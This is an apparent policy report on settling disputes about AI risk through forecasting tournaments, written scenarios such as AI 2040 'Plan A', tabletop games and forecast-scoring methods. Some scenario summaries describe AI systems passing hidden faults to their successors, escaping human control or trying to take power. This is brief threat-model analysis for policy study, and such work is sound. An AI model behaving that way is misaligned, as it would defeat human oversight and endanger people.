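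Both groups expected AI to exceed people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over the next 1,000 years, the groups gave similar chances (40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics) to a set of terrible outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. These answers suggest that much of the dispute about this century is about how fast AI will gain power, and sceptics can keep expecting slow change whatever happens by 2030.

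When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32 and 1 percent, so the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would change their estimates if other superforecasters did, and concerned participants would if alignment researchers did. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their minds only if surprising new evidence came to light. If so, both groups could imagine being persuaded but couldn't yet say what would persuade them. An organiser could follow up by asking those trusted peers what would change their own estimates.

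Such a project may well end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34 percent said beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some said they had learned when their opponent's theory held and when their own did. In a dispute over AI policy, the two sides might similarly agree that slowing down unilaterally is dangerous if China is six months behind and fairly safe if it is three years behind, even if neither side changes its overall estimate.

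A large disagreement about the size of the risk also doesn't have to mean a large disagreement about policy. Many of the sceptics thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

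## Testing policies in written scenarios and games

People can agree that a risk is too high and still support a policy that would do nothing to lower it. They can test a policy by writing a scenario, a story that starts on the day someone adopts the policy and describes who does what next and why. They can also act the story out as a game, with people playing the governments and companies.

Writing a scenario can expose a step that the case for a policy leaves out. If the United States and China agree to slow down in the story, the writer has to decide who makes the offer, why the other side accepts it and what inspectors check, all of which an essayist can leave out. Writing a scenario can also show that the policy depends on an actor doing something it wouldn't do, such as a company giving up its best product without being forced to.

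A scenario can't show how likely its outcome is. Someone could write a believable story in which a treaty works whether its chance of success is 60 percent or 1 percent, and readers will tend to guess too high because detail makes a story seem more likely.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenged anyone with an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence. The group thinks many proposals fail this test.

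At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a country could gain by cheating on an agreement, the writer has to let it try.

One of the group's examples is the goal of beating China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental work that people can. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asked what the United States would do next if an American company built AGI and showed it to the world a year before China could build its own. Gwern's possibilities included hacking Chinese AI programs as hard as possible without starting a nuclear war, asking the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, licensing the technology to China, or doing nothing and enjoying very fast economic growth.

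If the United States attacks, the writer has to say how a nuclear power responds. If it does nothing, China has AGI a year later, and it is unclear what the United States gained by getting there first. People who warn against slowing have to answer the same question about China, since they assume that Beijing could use a lead to control American policy before the United States caught up.

A policy can also fail because it doesn't affect the main problem. The group imagines a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In its story, the leading American company has a system that speeds up the company's research fiftyfold, but the company can't tell whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. With or without the law, the company may lose control if it keeps using the system, and it loses the lead if it shuts the system down.

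Supporters of the law can reply that they are worried about something else, such as criminals misusing AI while the courts still work. The group accepts that reply. The remaining disagreement is about which future is more likely, and the stories aren't evidence of that.

Passing the test should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, because a determined advocate can probably invent a happy ending for almost any policy. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid, which is a reason to consider the bid but not to accept it. It is more informative if an advocate tries hard and can't write a happy ending.

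One reader objected that the equilibrium test is useless for leaders like Trump, whose tariffs and export policies seemed to follow ego or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television, American policy might change completely even though American interests had not. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan may rely on a leader acting irrationally, as long as its author says so and gives a reason to expect it.

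Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide, overrule and enforce. If nobody in the story could lawfully order a pause, adding detail won't fix the scenario. An author can meet this objection by naming the law or office that authorizes each order.

### AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project applied the method to its own policy. Its *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a story in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The authors recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it, so the story is a conditional forecast of what would follow if they did.

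The plan has five main stages:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which each country lets the other inspect.
3. In the early 2030s, companies train better models below a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
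4. In the mid-2030s, the countries hold the limit at the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, once they are confident that the systems are aligned, they let AI go further.

The scenario is based on very different assumptions about the United States and China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains that the United States is wise "by narrative fiat", while everyone else follows their own interests. China signs because it also fears moving too fast, and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

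The plan then has to work even if China cheats. The authors estimate that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others. They think a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A sceptic can test the plan by lowering the 98.5 percent estimate. If investigators found only 95 percent, the hidden stock would be more than three times as large, and the secret project might need much less time.

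Writing the story also changed the plan. The group wanted a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, but noticed that much of the technology for verifying a pause didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, and now gives the work a higher priority in real life. Alexander thinks development would take one or two years, so somebody would have to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029.

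The group also considered a complete and permanent pause. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* rejects this option because the pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and because a longer pause gives a secret project more time. Alexander's precedents are the START and New START nuclear treaties, which together lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The group therefore agrees with Grace, against wolajacy, that a pause would end, but it regards the end as a danger because the race would resume.

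### What the critics of Plan A said

Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Semafor also asked whether optimism about AI might persuade more people than fear, and Kokotajlo replied that the group's goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would find the deal attractive because it would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Those are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors can check whether countries comply with a deal, but that wouldn't settle this disagreement over its terms.

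Plan A can be partly defended, because it is legitimate to assume that someone adopts a policy in order to find out what it would do, as in the question about a tied Senate vote. But Plan A also depends on more than a decade of further American decisions, and it assumes that all of those are wise too. A president who offered China the best American algorithms would have to deal with Congress, the armed forces and the companies that own the algorithms, and the story needs to explain why each of them would go along.

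*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes a later step, when all research is public but countries still have to decide which training methods to ban. In the story, Xi bargains and threatens before agreeing to a ban that also binds the United States. The general rule in the story is that countries ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe. According to the critique, this leaves the outcome to force, so the "deal" mainly lets each country see what the others are doing.

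Other readers suggested neglected scenarios. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the US government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, since it has the legal means and the companies are unpopular. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted to know more about what happens under the plan if AI's ability to improve itself stalls.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, rejects the plan's economics and suggests that one plainly absurd premise is reason to treat a whole scenario as absurd. That rule is too strong, because inspectors could find chips whether or not the economy later doubled every year. But Alexander expects enormous growth to give everyone a reason to support the plan, and that reason is implausible if the growth is.

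Recent events make one early step a little more believable. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Days earlier, an article in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and agreeing on unspecified guardrails is much easier than letting a rival inspect your data centres.

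### Five futures instead of one

Plan A follows one path, and a policy that works on that path may fail on another. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (July 2025) contains five scenarios, each with more than one ending.

Staff at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They dropped job losses, for example, because those depend largely on how much AI can do by itself. The nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether anyone knows a reliable way to align very capable systems, whether the American lead over China is less than a year, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement.

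Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The staff discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they assumed that the United States and China wouldn't enter an all-out AI race unless AI could automate AI research, which by itself removes 128 combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten stories, which they revised with the help of 20 experts. In the first draft, an arms race led to open conflict. Reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the final version has both endings.

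An assessor tests a policy against the whole set by adding it to each scenario and asking what changes. The table shows this test for the three-year limit that binds only American companies. The last column is an illustration, not the centre's assessment.

| Scenario | What happens | Effect of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | A shortage of data slows progress, and small, cheap models spread. One ending has a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks. | Very little. Progress has already slowed, and attackers use models that are widely available. |
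| Big AI | Progress is steady. In one ending, a few private companies control development. | It gives researchers time, but may protect the companies that already lead. |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows training. Development then continues under control, or competition returns. | It helps if China adopts a similar limit after the incident. |
| Arms Race | Both governments launch huge AI projects, which end in a standoff or a war over Taiwan. | It weakens the United States at the worst time, and Congress would probably repeal it. |
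| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. In one ending, AI systems try to take power. | It could prevent the disaster, or a Chinese system could cause the same one. |

The limit does best where China has a reason to follow and worst in the arms race. Its supporters might therefore add a clause that suspends it if a Chinese company comes within three months of the leaders, then test the amended law in all five scenarios. They could also look for measures that do reasonably well in every scenario, which is the aim of robust decision making. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations used two scenarios to look for actions worth taking in either.

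Counting the scenarios in which a policy works is not a sound way to estimate its chances of success. The centre considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios and decided not to. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, because it judged misuse more relevant to policymakers, though it didn't think such futures unlikely. A set chosen this way will contain more trouble than a random sample of futures.

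The factors include whether the American lead is less than a year and whether any developer is at least a year ahead, but not whether China leads. An assessor would have to add that case to test the warning against slowing.

### Playing governments and companies

In a written scenario, the writer controls every character. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the American president, the Chinese leadership and the heads of AI companies, and a facilitator decides what their moves lead to. The AI Futures Project runs these exercises because each player pursues the goals of one role, so the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium.

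In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising. International agreements and the difficulty of keeping them were recurring themes. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

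The instability of races in these results fits the warning against continuing, and the trouble with agreements supports people who doubt that a treaty would hold. But the results are evidence about how people play this game. Its designers and facilitators decide how fast AI improves, how much a lead is worth and how often cheats get away with it, all of which are in dispute. If the rules make a lead decisive, the teams have good reason to race. An analyst playing Xi also has only an analyst's idea of what Xi would do, and loses nothing if the game ends in war.

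An organiser who runs only a few games may also miss a common outcome. If an outcome happens in 30 percent of games, there is a 24 percent chance that it won't happen in any of four.

Unlike history, a game can be run many times from the same position, so organisers could toss a coin before each run to decide whether a limit binds the American companies. Suppose a rival came to dominate in 30 percent of games without the limit and 50 percent with it. Organisers would need about 93 games under each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The result would still only show the limit's effect under the game's rules, which might differ from its effect in the real world.

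A single game can still be useful if a player makes a move that nobody had thought of. If the Chinese team responds to an American limit by hiring the researchers the limit left idle, supporters of the limit need a response to that move, even if other teams would rarely make it.

### Two stories for each policy

Critics and advocates can test the two warnings used throughout this report by writing two stories about each policy. The critic writes a story in which the policy ends in disaster, and the advocate writes one in which it works. Both stories start from the same facts in January 2027. Each writer then marks the first step in the other's story that seems implausible. The table summarizes possible results, though real stories would need several pages.

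| Policy | Story | First step an opponent might mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies set their own pace | **Critic:** AI systems take over AI research, pass a hidden fault to their successors and escape human control. | After several serious incidents, companies keep using controls that have failed. |
| Companies set their own pace | **Advocate:** American companies stay ahead and repair each model before they build the next. | Companies in a close race accept long delays whenever they find a fault. |
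| The United States slows alone | **Critic:** China overtakes, gains a large military advantage and dictates American policy. | Congress keeps the limit in force after China has taken the lead. |
| The United States slows alone | **Advocate:** Researchers use the time to solve the main alignment problems, and China stays behind. | Chinese companies can't make progress without American models to copy. |

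The critic may then repair the step that the opponent marked. In the story where China overtakes, the critic could say that Chinese companies hide their best models, so Congress learns about them too late. If the repaired story reaches the same ending without depending on anything equally doubtful, the marked step was an unimportant detail. If it now depends on China keeping a secret for a year, the critic has found a condition that the original warning left out.

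The two disaster stories have a similar weakness. In one, companies and governments hardly react to a series of AI incidents, and in the other, Congress hardly reacts to a Chinese lead. Either could happen, since a competitor may be afraid to stop and a legislature may be slow. But someone who finds the inaction believable in only one story should be able to explain the difference.

Some policies have much more written material to test than others. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, which differ in whether the United States keeps its lead over China. But Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and asked for competing scenarios.

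Once the authors have fixed their story, an organiser can give forecasters from both camps the steps still in dispute and ask how likely each is, assuming that everything before it has happened.

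## Checking whether the forecasters deserve trust

An organiser who collects forecasts must still decide how much weight to give them. Nobody can score a forecast about catastrophe by 2035 in time to inform the policy decision, and events will test only the forecasts about the policy that is adopted. The organiser can instead check how well the forecasters do on problems with known answers, whether their probabilities are consistent with each other, and how well they predict one another's answers. Each of these skills differs from forecasting an AI catastrophe, so a good result justifies only some trust.

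### What would have happened in a game

Anyone can save a computer game, change one thing and play on from the same point. Comparing the two endings shows what the change did.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, used simulations this way in a programme called FOCUS. Analysts often draw lessons from a failure by guessing what would have happened if they had worked differently. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* reports that hardly anyone had measured which ways of guessing are accurate, so the programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and some of the superforecasters entered an IARPA tournament of this kind.

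*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports results from an IARPA-funded contest in which teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 what-if questions about a simulated game. Each member listed at least five factors that might affect the outcome, made a forecast, and revised it after talking to the team. The best way the researchers found to combine the answers was to use each member's first forecast as well as the revised one, which lowered the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members with better "factual outcome accuracy", apparently their skill at judging what really happened in the game, raised the error score by 0.0019.

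These differences are tiny and may be due to chance, but they don't support the assumption that the people best at judging what happened are also best at judging what would have happened otherwise. An organiser who wants forecasts about the effects of policies should test people on questions about effects.

### ForecastBench-Sim

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes such a test, built mainly for AI models. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60, with tables and maps, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. The computer then continues the game, and the researchers score the forecasts.

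The design allows three kinds of question:

- An ordinary forecast, P(Y): will the Komi civilisation have more than 25 cities at turn 240?
- A conditional forecast, P(Y|X): among many simulated games in which a civilisation becomes a republic, how often does it have more than 25 cities at turn 240? The released version doesn't include these yet.
- An interventional forecast, P(Y|do X): if the researchers copy this saved game, turn Komi into a republic and play on, will it have more than 25 cities at turn 240?

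A government choosing a policy needs to know what effect each option would have. Lee and colleagues tested two interventions in a game, changing a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They measured how much closer a model's forecasts came to the altered game's outcome when they told the model about the change. All nine models' forecasts improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

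A control experiment gives less reason for confidence. The researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing, to see whether the word "if" alone affected its answers. Its Brier score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real condition about the republic, the score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model was reacting to the content of the condition. But always answering 50 percent would have scored better, at 0.25, so the result gives no sign that the model reacted correctly.

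Scoring each version of the game separately can also favour the forecaster who is worse at predicting a policy's effect. Suppose a law raises a capital city's risk of capture from 10 to 14 percent. One forecaster says 12 percent with or without the law, and another says 20 percent without it and 24 percent with it. On average, a forecast's Brier score exceeds the best possible score by the square of its distance from the true probability. The excess is 0.0004 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second, so the first scores better, even though only the second correctly predicts that the law adds 4 percentage points. Organisers who care about policy effects should therefore replay both versions many times and also score the difference each forecaster predicts between them.

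Simulations are also useful for testing AI forecasters because a freshly generated game has no published outcome that could leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that such leaks make scores on real events hard to trust. It also warns that good scores may not carry over to real forecasting, and simulations don't solve that problem.

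Lee and colleagues' results suggest that skill at forecasting events in Freeciv carries over only partly to real-world questions. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.63 for Freeciv questions 30 turns ahead, but only 0.17 for questions 150 turns ahead, which could easily be chance. They also point out that Freeciv's rules never change and its computer players follow fixed routines, whereas real opponents adapt. Congress and the Chinese government would adapt to an AI law.

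The test can't yet rank people. In a pilot, ten participants answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts did no better than assigning equal probability to every possible answer. Also, an expert on Chinese chipmaking might do badly at Freeciv but still be right about chips.

In a related analysis, an AI model forecast the treasuries of civilisations in a game 180 to 210 turns ahead. About half ended up below a level that the model had given them only a 10 percent chance of falling below. This kind of overconfidence matters to anyone who relies on AI models to forecast disasters, and researchers can use games to detect it quickly because they can generate as many collapses as they need.

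### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

There are fewer real-world tests, but some old forecasts can now be checked. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* after the last deadline passed in 2022.

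| Topic | How often change came within 25 years | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 of 42 questions | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 9 of 40 questions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than non-experts. They even beat a formula based on how often countries actually went nuclear, a rate known only in hindsight. Their advantage didn't come just from raising more alarms, since when they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts. Experts on borders had no advantage over non-experts, and as deadlines grew more distant, both groups' accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

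Only 13 people took part in the study in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they judged about one country a minute. Tetlock and colleagues also picked variables that change slowly and have known causes, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

One possible reason for the difference between the two topics is that a nuclear programme takes years and needs special equipment, so a specialist knows where to look. Building a chip industry is similar. The study therefore gives some reason to trust specialists on how many advanced chips China will be able to make in 2030, but much less reason to trust anyone on whether a new kind of AI system will seek power, because that isn't a slow change with known causes.

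The 1997 group also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years. Proliferation experts put it at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. There was no nuclear war, so the experts scored better. Whenever a catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability score best on it. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

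For forecasts of unlikely catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens, where f is the forecast probability. If a catastrophe happens, a person who gave it 1 percent and a person who gave it 0.1 percent have almost the same Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9 (lower is better). Forecasters who expect logarithmic scoring therefore have a stronger reason not to round a small risk down to zero. If no catastrophe happens, neither score distinguishes much between the two people.

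### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a more recent record, including forecasts about AI. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions resolved so far, except those about AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

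| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Language models improved much faster than most people expected, and that one fact explains all four rows, so together they are little more evidence than a single row would be. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which greatly overstates the evidence because it treats the rows as independent.

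The experts may also have forecast AI better just because they are more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups expected green hydrogen (made with renewable electricity) and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to advance faster than they did, and the experts were further off. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

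The AI results don't favour either warning over the other. They weaken the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk only where those estimates depended on slow progress. Fast progress also makes the warning against slowing more urgent, since a rival could gain more from a lead in a fast-moving technology.

The institute found that correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. This may be partly because the test had little power to detect a link. Most of the questions weren't about AI, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it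 still didn't clearly beat the extended trend.

The next set of questions resolves in 2030, too late for a decision in 2027. Until then, an organiser can't settle the dispute by asking only the people with the best scores.

### Whether the numbers fit together

A check that needs no outcome is to see whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other. The estimates for a policy have to average out in the same way as those for a warning sign. For a pause, if P(C) is the overall risk of catastrophe,

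P(C) = P(pause) × P(C|pause) + P(no pause) × P(C|no pause).

Suppose someone puts the chance of a pause at 20 percent, and the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent with a pause and 15 percent without one. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 15, or 13 percent. If the same person told a newspaper last month that the overall risk was 20 percent, at least one of the answers is wrong. Changing the chance of a pause can't resolve the contradiction, because a weighted average of 5 and 15 can't exceed 15. The person may have been picturing a more reckless pace when talking to the newspaper, and the organiser should ask about this before anyone uses either figure.

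The rule applies to conditional probabilities but not to interventional ones, which are the risks if someone imposes the policy. In the earlier example, where governments usually pause when the danger is high, the overall risk is 11.8 percent. The weighted average of the conditional risks, 20.3 and 8.0 percent, matches that figure. The weighted average of the interventional risks, 10.3 and 15.5 percent, is 13.9 percent, even though every number is correct. An organiser running this check has to ask for both kinds of probability, or they will accuse careful forecasters of contradicting themselves.

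A forecaster's estimates for different periods should also be consistent with each other. If the risk of an event is 1 percent every year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, most forecasters who saw at least a 10 percent risk over five years raised it too little for longer periods. A constant risk of 10 percent every five years comes to 41 percent over 25 years. The risk from AI may well rise or fall with time, so a forecaster can depart from the formula but should be able to explain why.

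AI forecasters often fail consistency checks, which Paleka has helped design for language models. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested ways to fix these failures in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They asked an AI forecaster built on GPT-5.1 groups of questions whose answers must fit together. For example, a candidate can't be less likely to win by at least 1 percent of the vote than by at least 5 percent. A system that answers each question separately often breaks this rule.

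| Repair | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | All |
| Ask a language model without special training to reconcile them | +4.0% | All |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | 82–90% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues trained their own model without the forecaster's reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent. An organiser who finds a contradiction in a person's answers should probably also go back to that person's reasons, because adjusting the numbers until they add up may leave the original mistake in place.

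Passing the consistency check is only weak evidence that a forecaster deserves trust, because someone who thinks AI can't cause a catastrophe under any policy, and answers zero every time, would also pass.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Forecasters work harder when they know someone will score them, but a forecast about 2035 can't be scored for years. Reciprocal scoring avoids this delay. The organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams, asks each member to predict the other team's median forecast, and can score them as soon as both teams have answered.

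Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why scoring two teams on how well they predict each other's answers might produce honest forecasts. If each team expects the other to try to be accurate, its best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer it can. The method also works for questions whose answers will never be known, such as how an AI law would have turned out if Congress had passed it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and scored others on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

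The researchers had to use questions with known answers in that experiment to measure accuracy. On questions about AI catastrophe, the two teams may share a mistake. If two teams of superforecasters in 2022 had predicted each other's answers about the mathematical olympiad, both would have answered about 2 percent and earned nearly perfect scores.

The method can also give worse scores to people who know more than others. Suppose a former engineer at a Chinese AI company has good reason to think that the risk of China taking the lead is 30 percent, but expects the other team's median to be 5 percent. The engineer would expect a squared error of 0.0625 for answering 30 percent and zero for answering 5 percent. If the engineer answered 5 percent to get the better score, the organiser would lose the information that made the engineer worth recruiting.

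Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such scores are imperfect substitutes for real accuracy. Organisers also have to write rules that prevent the teams from colluding or settling on an easy guess. The paper suggests asking both kinds of question, so that people give their own forecast and predict the other team's. The engineer could then answer 30 to one question and 5 to the other. The organiser can use a gap like that to decide whom to interview, as long as people aren't penalised for their own answers.

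Forecasters' accuracy has so far had no clear link with their views on extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on who is in the teams. Two teams of sceptics will agree on a low number, and two teams of worried researchers will agree on a high one. Both teams should therefore contain the same mixture of sceptics, worried researchers and generalists. Even then, close agreement would show only that people can predict the middle of a mixed group's views.

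### Warnings that change what happens

A forecast can also fail because people believed it. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate scientists, whose warnings helped persuade governments to invest in green technology, which makes the worst outcomes less likely. If the scientists allowed for this reaction in their forecasts, they might reduce the worry that led to it.

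A forecaster can sometimes find a number that stays accurate after people react to it. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20 percent if nobody takes precautions, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts precautions that cut the risk by one point. A forecast of 10 percent would then be right, because it would cut the risk to 10 percent. A forecast of 20 percent would cut the risk to zero and look like a false alarm, but a forecaster who wanted to prevent the disaster would publish it.

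If the government acts only when a forecast reaches some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose it does nothing about forecasts below 15 percent, which leaves the risk at 20 percent, and takes strong measures at 15 percent or above, which cut the risk to 5 percent. Then any forecast below 15 percent is too low, and any forecast of 15 percent or more is too high.

Unfolding Atlas recommends conditional forecasts, which solve the problem because a forecaster can truthfully say that the risk is 20 percent without the measures and 5 percent with them, however the government reacts. The post adds that some of the disagreement about AI may come from people assuming different reactions without saying so. Stefan Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating how much people will respond to a danger. The two disaster stories described earlier, in which governments hardly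 react, may both show this bias.

But if the government heeds the warning, nobody can test the 20 percent forecast, as with any warning about a policy that is never tried.

The policy that does go ahead may not provide much of a test either. A supporter of a treaty might put the risk of catastrophe by 2035 at 4 percent with the treaty and 10 percent without it, while a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent in both cases. If governments sign the treaty and no catastrophe comes, that outcome was 96 percent likely on the supporter's view and 99.9 percent likely on the sceptic's. A reader who began with even odds between them should then favour the sceptic by 51 to 49. If governments sign nothing and there is still no catastrophe, the odds would be about 53 to 47. The absence of a catastrophe would be strong evidence only against a much higher forecast. If the supporter had put the risk without a treaty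 at 90 percent, and no treaty and no catastrophe followed, the same reader would give that view a 9 percent chance of being right.

### Excuses for failed forecasts

People seldom change their minds as much as they should, even when the results are clear. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that experts were overconfident, based on about 29,000 predictions from 284 of them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two excuses people make for failed forecasts, that the event almost happened and that it will still happen later. In 2035, someone who had warned against continuing AI development could say that a swarm of AI agents nearly took over the internet, or that one will by 2045. Someone who had warned against slowing development could say that China nearly took the lead, or that it will by 2045.

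Such excuses are sometimes true, and there is a fair way to test the first. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the old nuclear forecasts as if Iran had obtained the bomb by 2008, which they considered a moderately plausible alternative. The proliferation experts' advantage over non-experts grew slightly. When they rescored the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, border experts still had no advantage. Anyone who wants credit for a near miss should accept the same rescoring for their opponents' near misses.

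Conditional forecasts also let forecasters use the excuse mentioned earlier, that a delay was too short to test the policy. The excuse may be fair, but not if people decide what counts as a long enough delay after seeing the result. Tetlock and colleagues observe that people hold inconvenient evidence to a higher standard than convenient evidence, asking whether they must believe it rather than whether they can.

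In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) borrows Hirschman's term "self-subversion" for a willingness to admit that one's opponents may be right about what would have happened. In the dispute over Reagan and the Soviet collapse, each side would admit that the other's explanation might be true. Tetlock says superforecasters tend to think this way. An organiser could ask each camp for a similar admission about AI, before events give anyone a reason to refuse.

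### What to write down in advance

Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree on bets and stake their reputations on them. Each side says how likely it thinks a result is and how much that result would change its mind. A public scorecard then shows whether it changed its mind as much as it said it would. The table applies this method to the two warnings. All the entries are invented, and the present estimates are the ones used earlier.

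| To write down | Warning against continuing | Warning against slowing |
|---|---|---|
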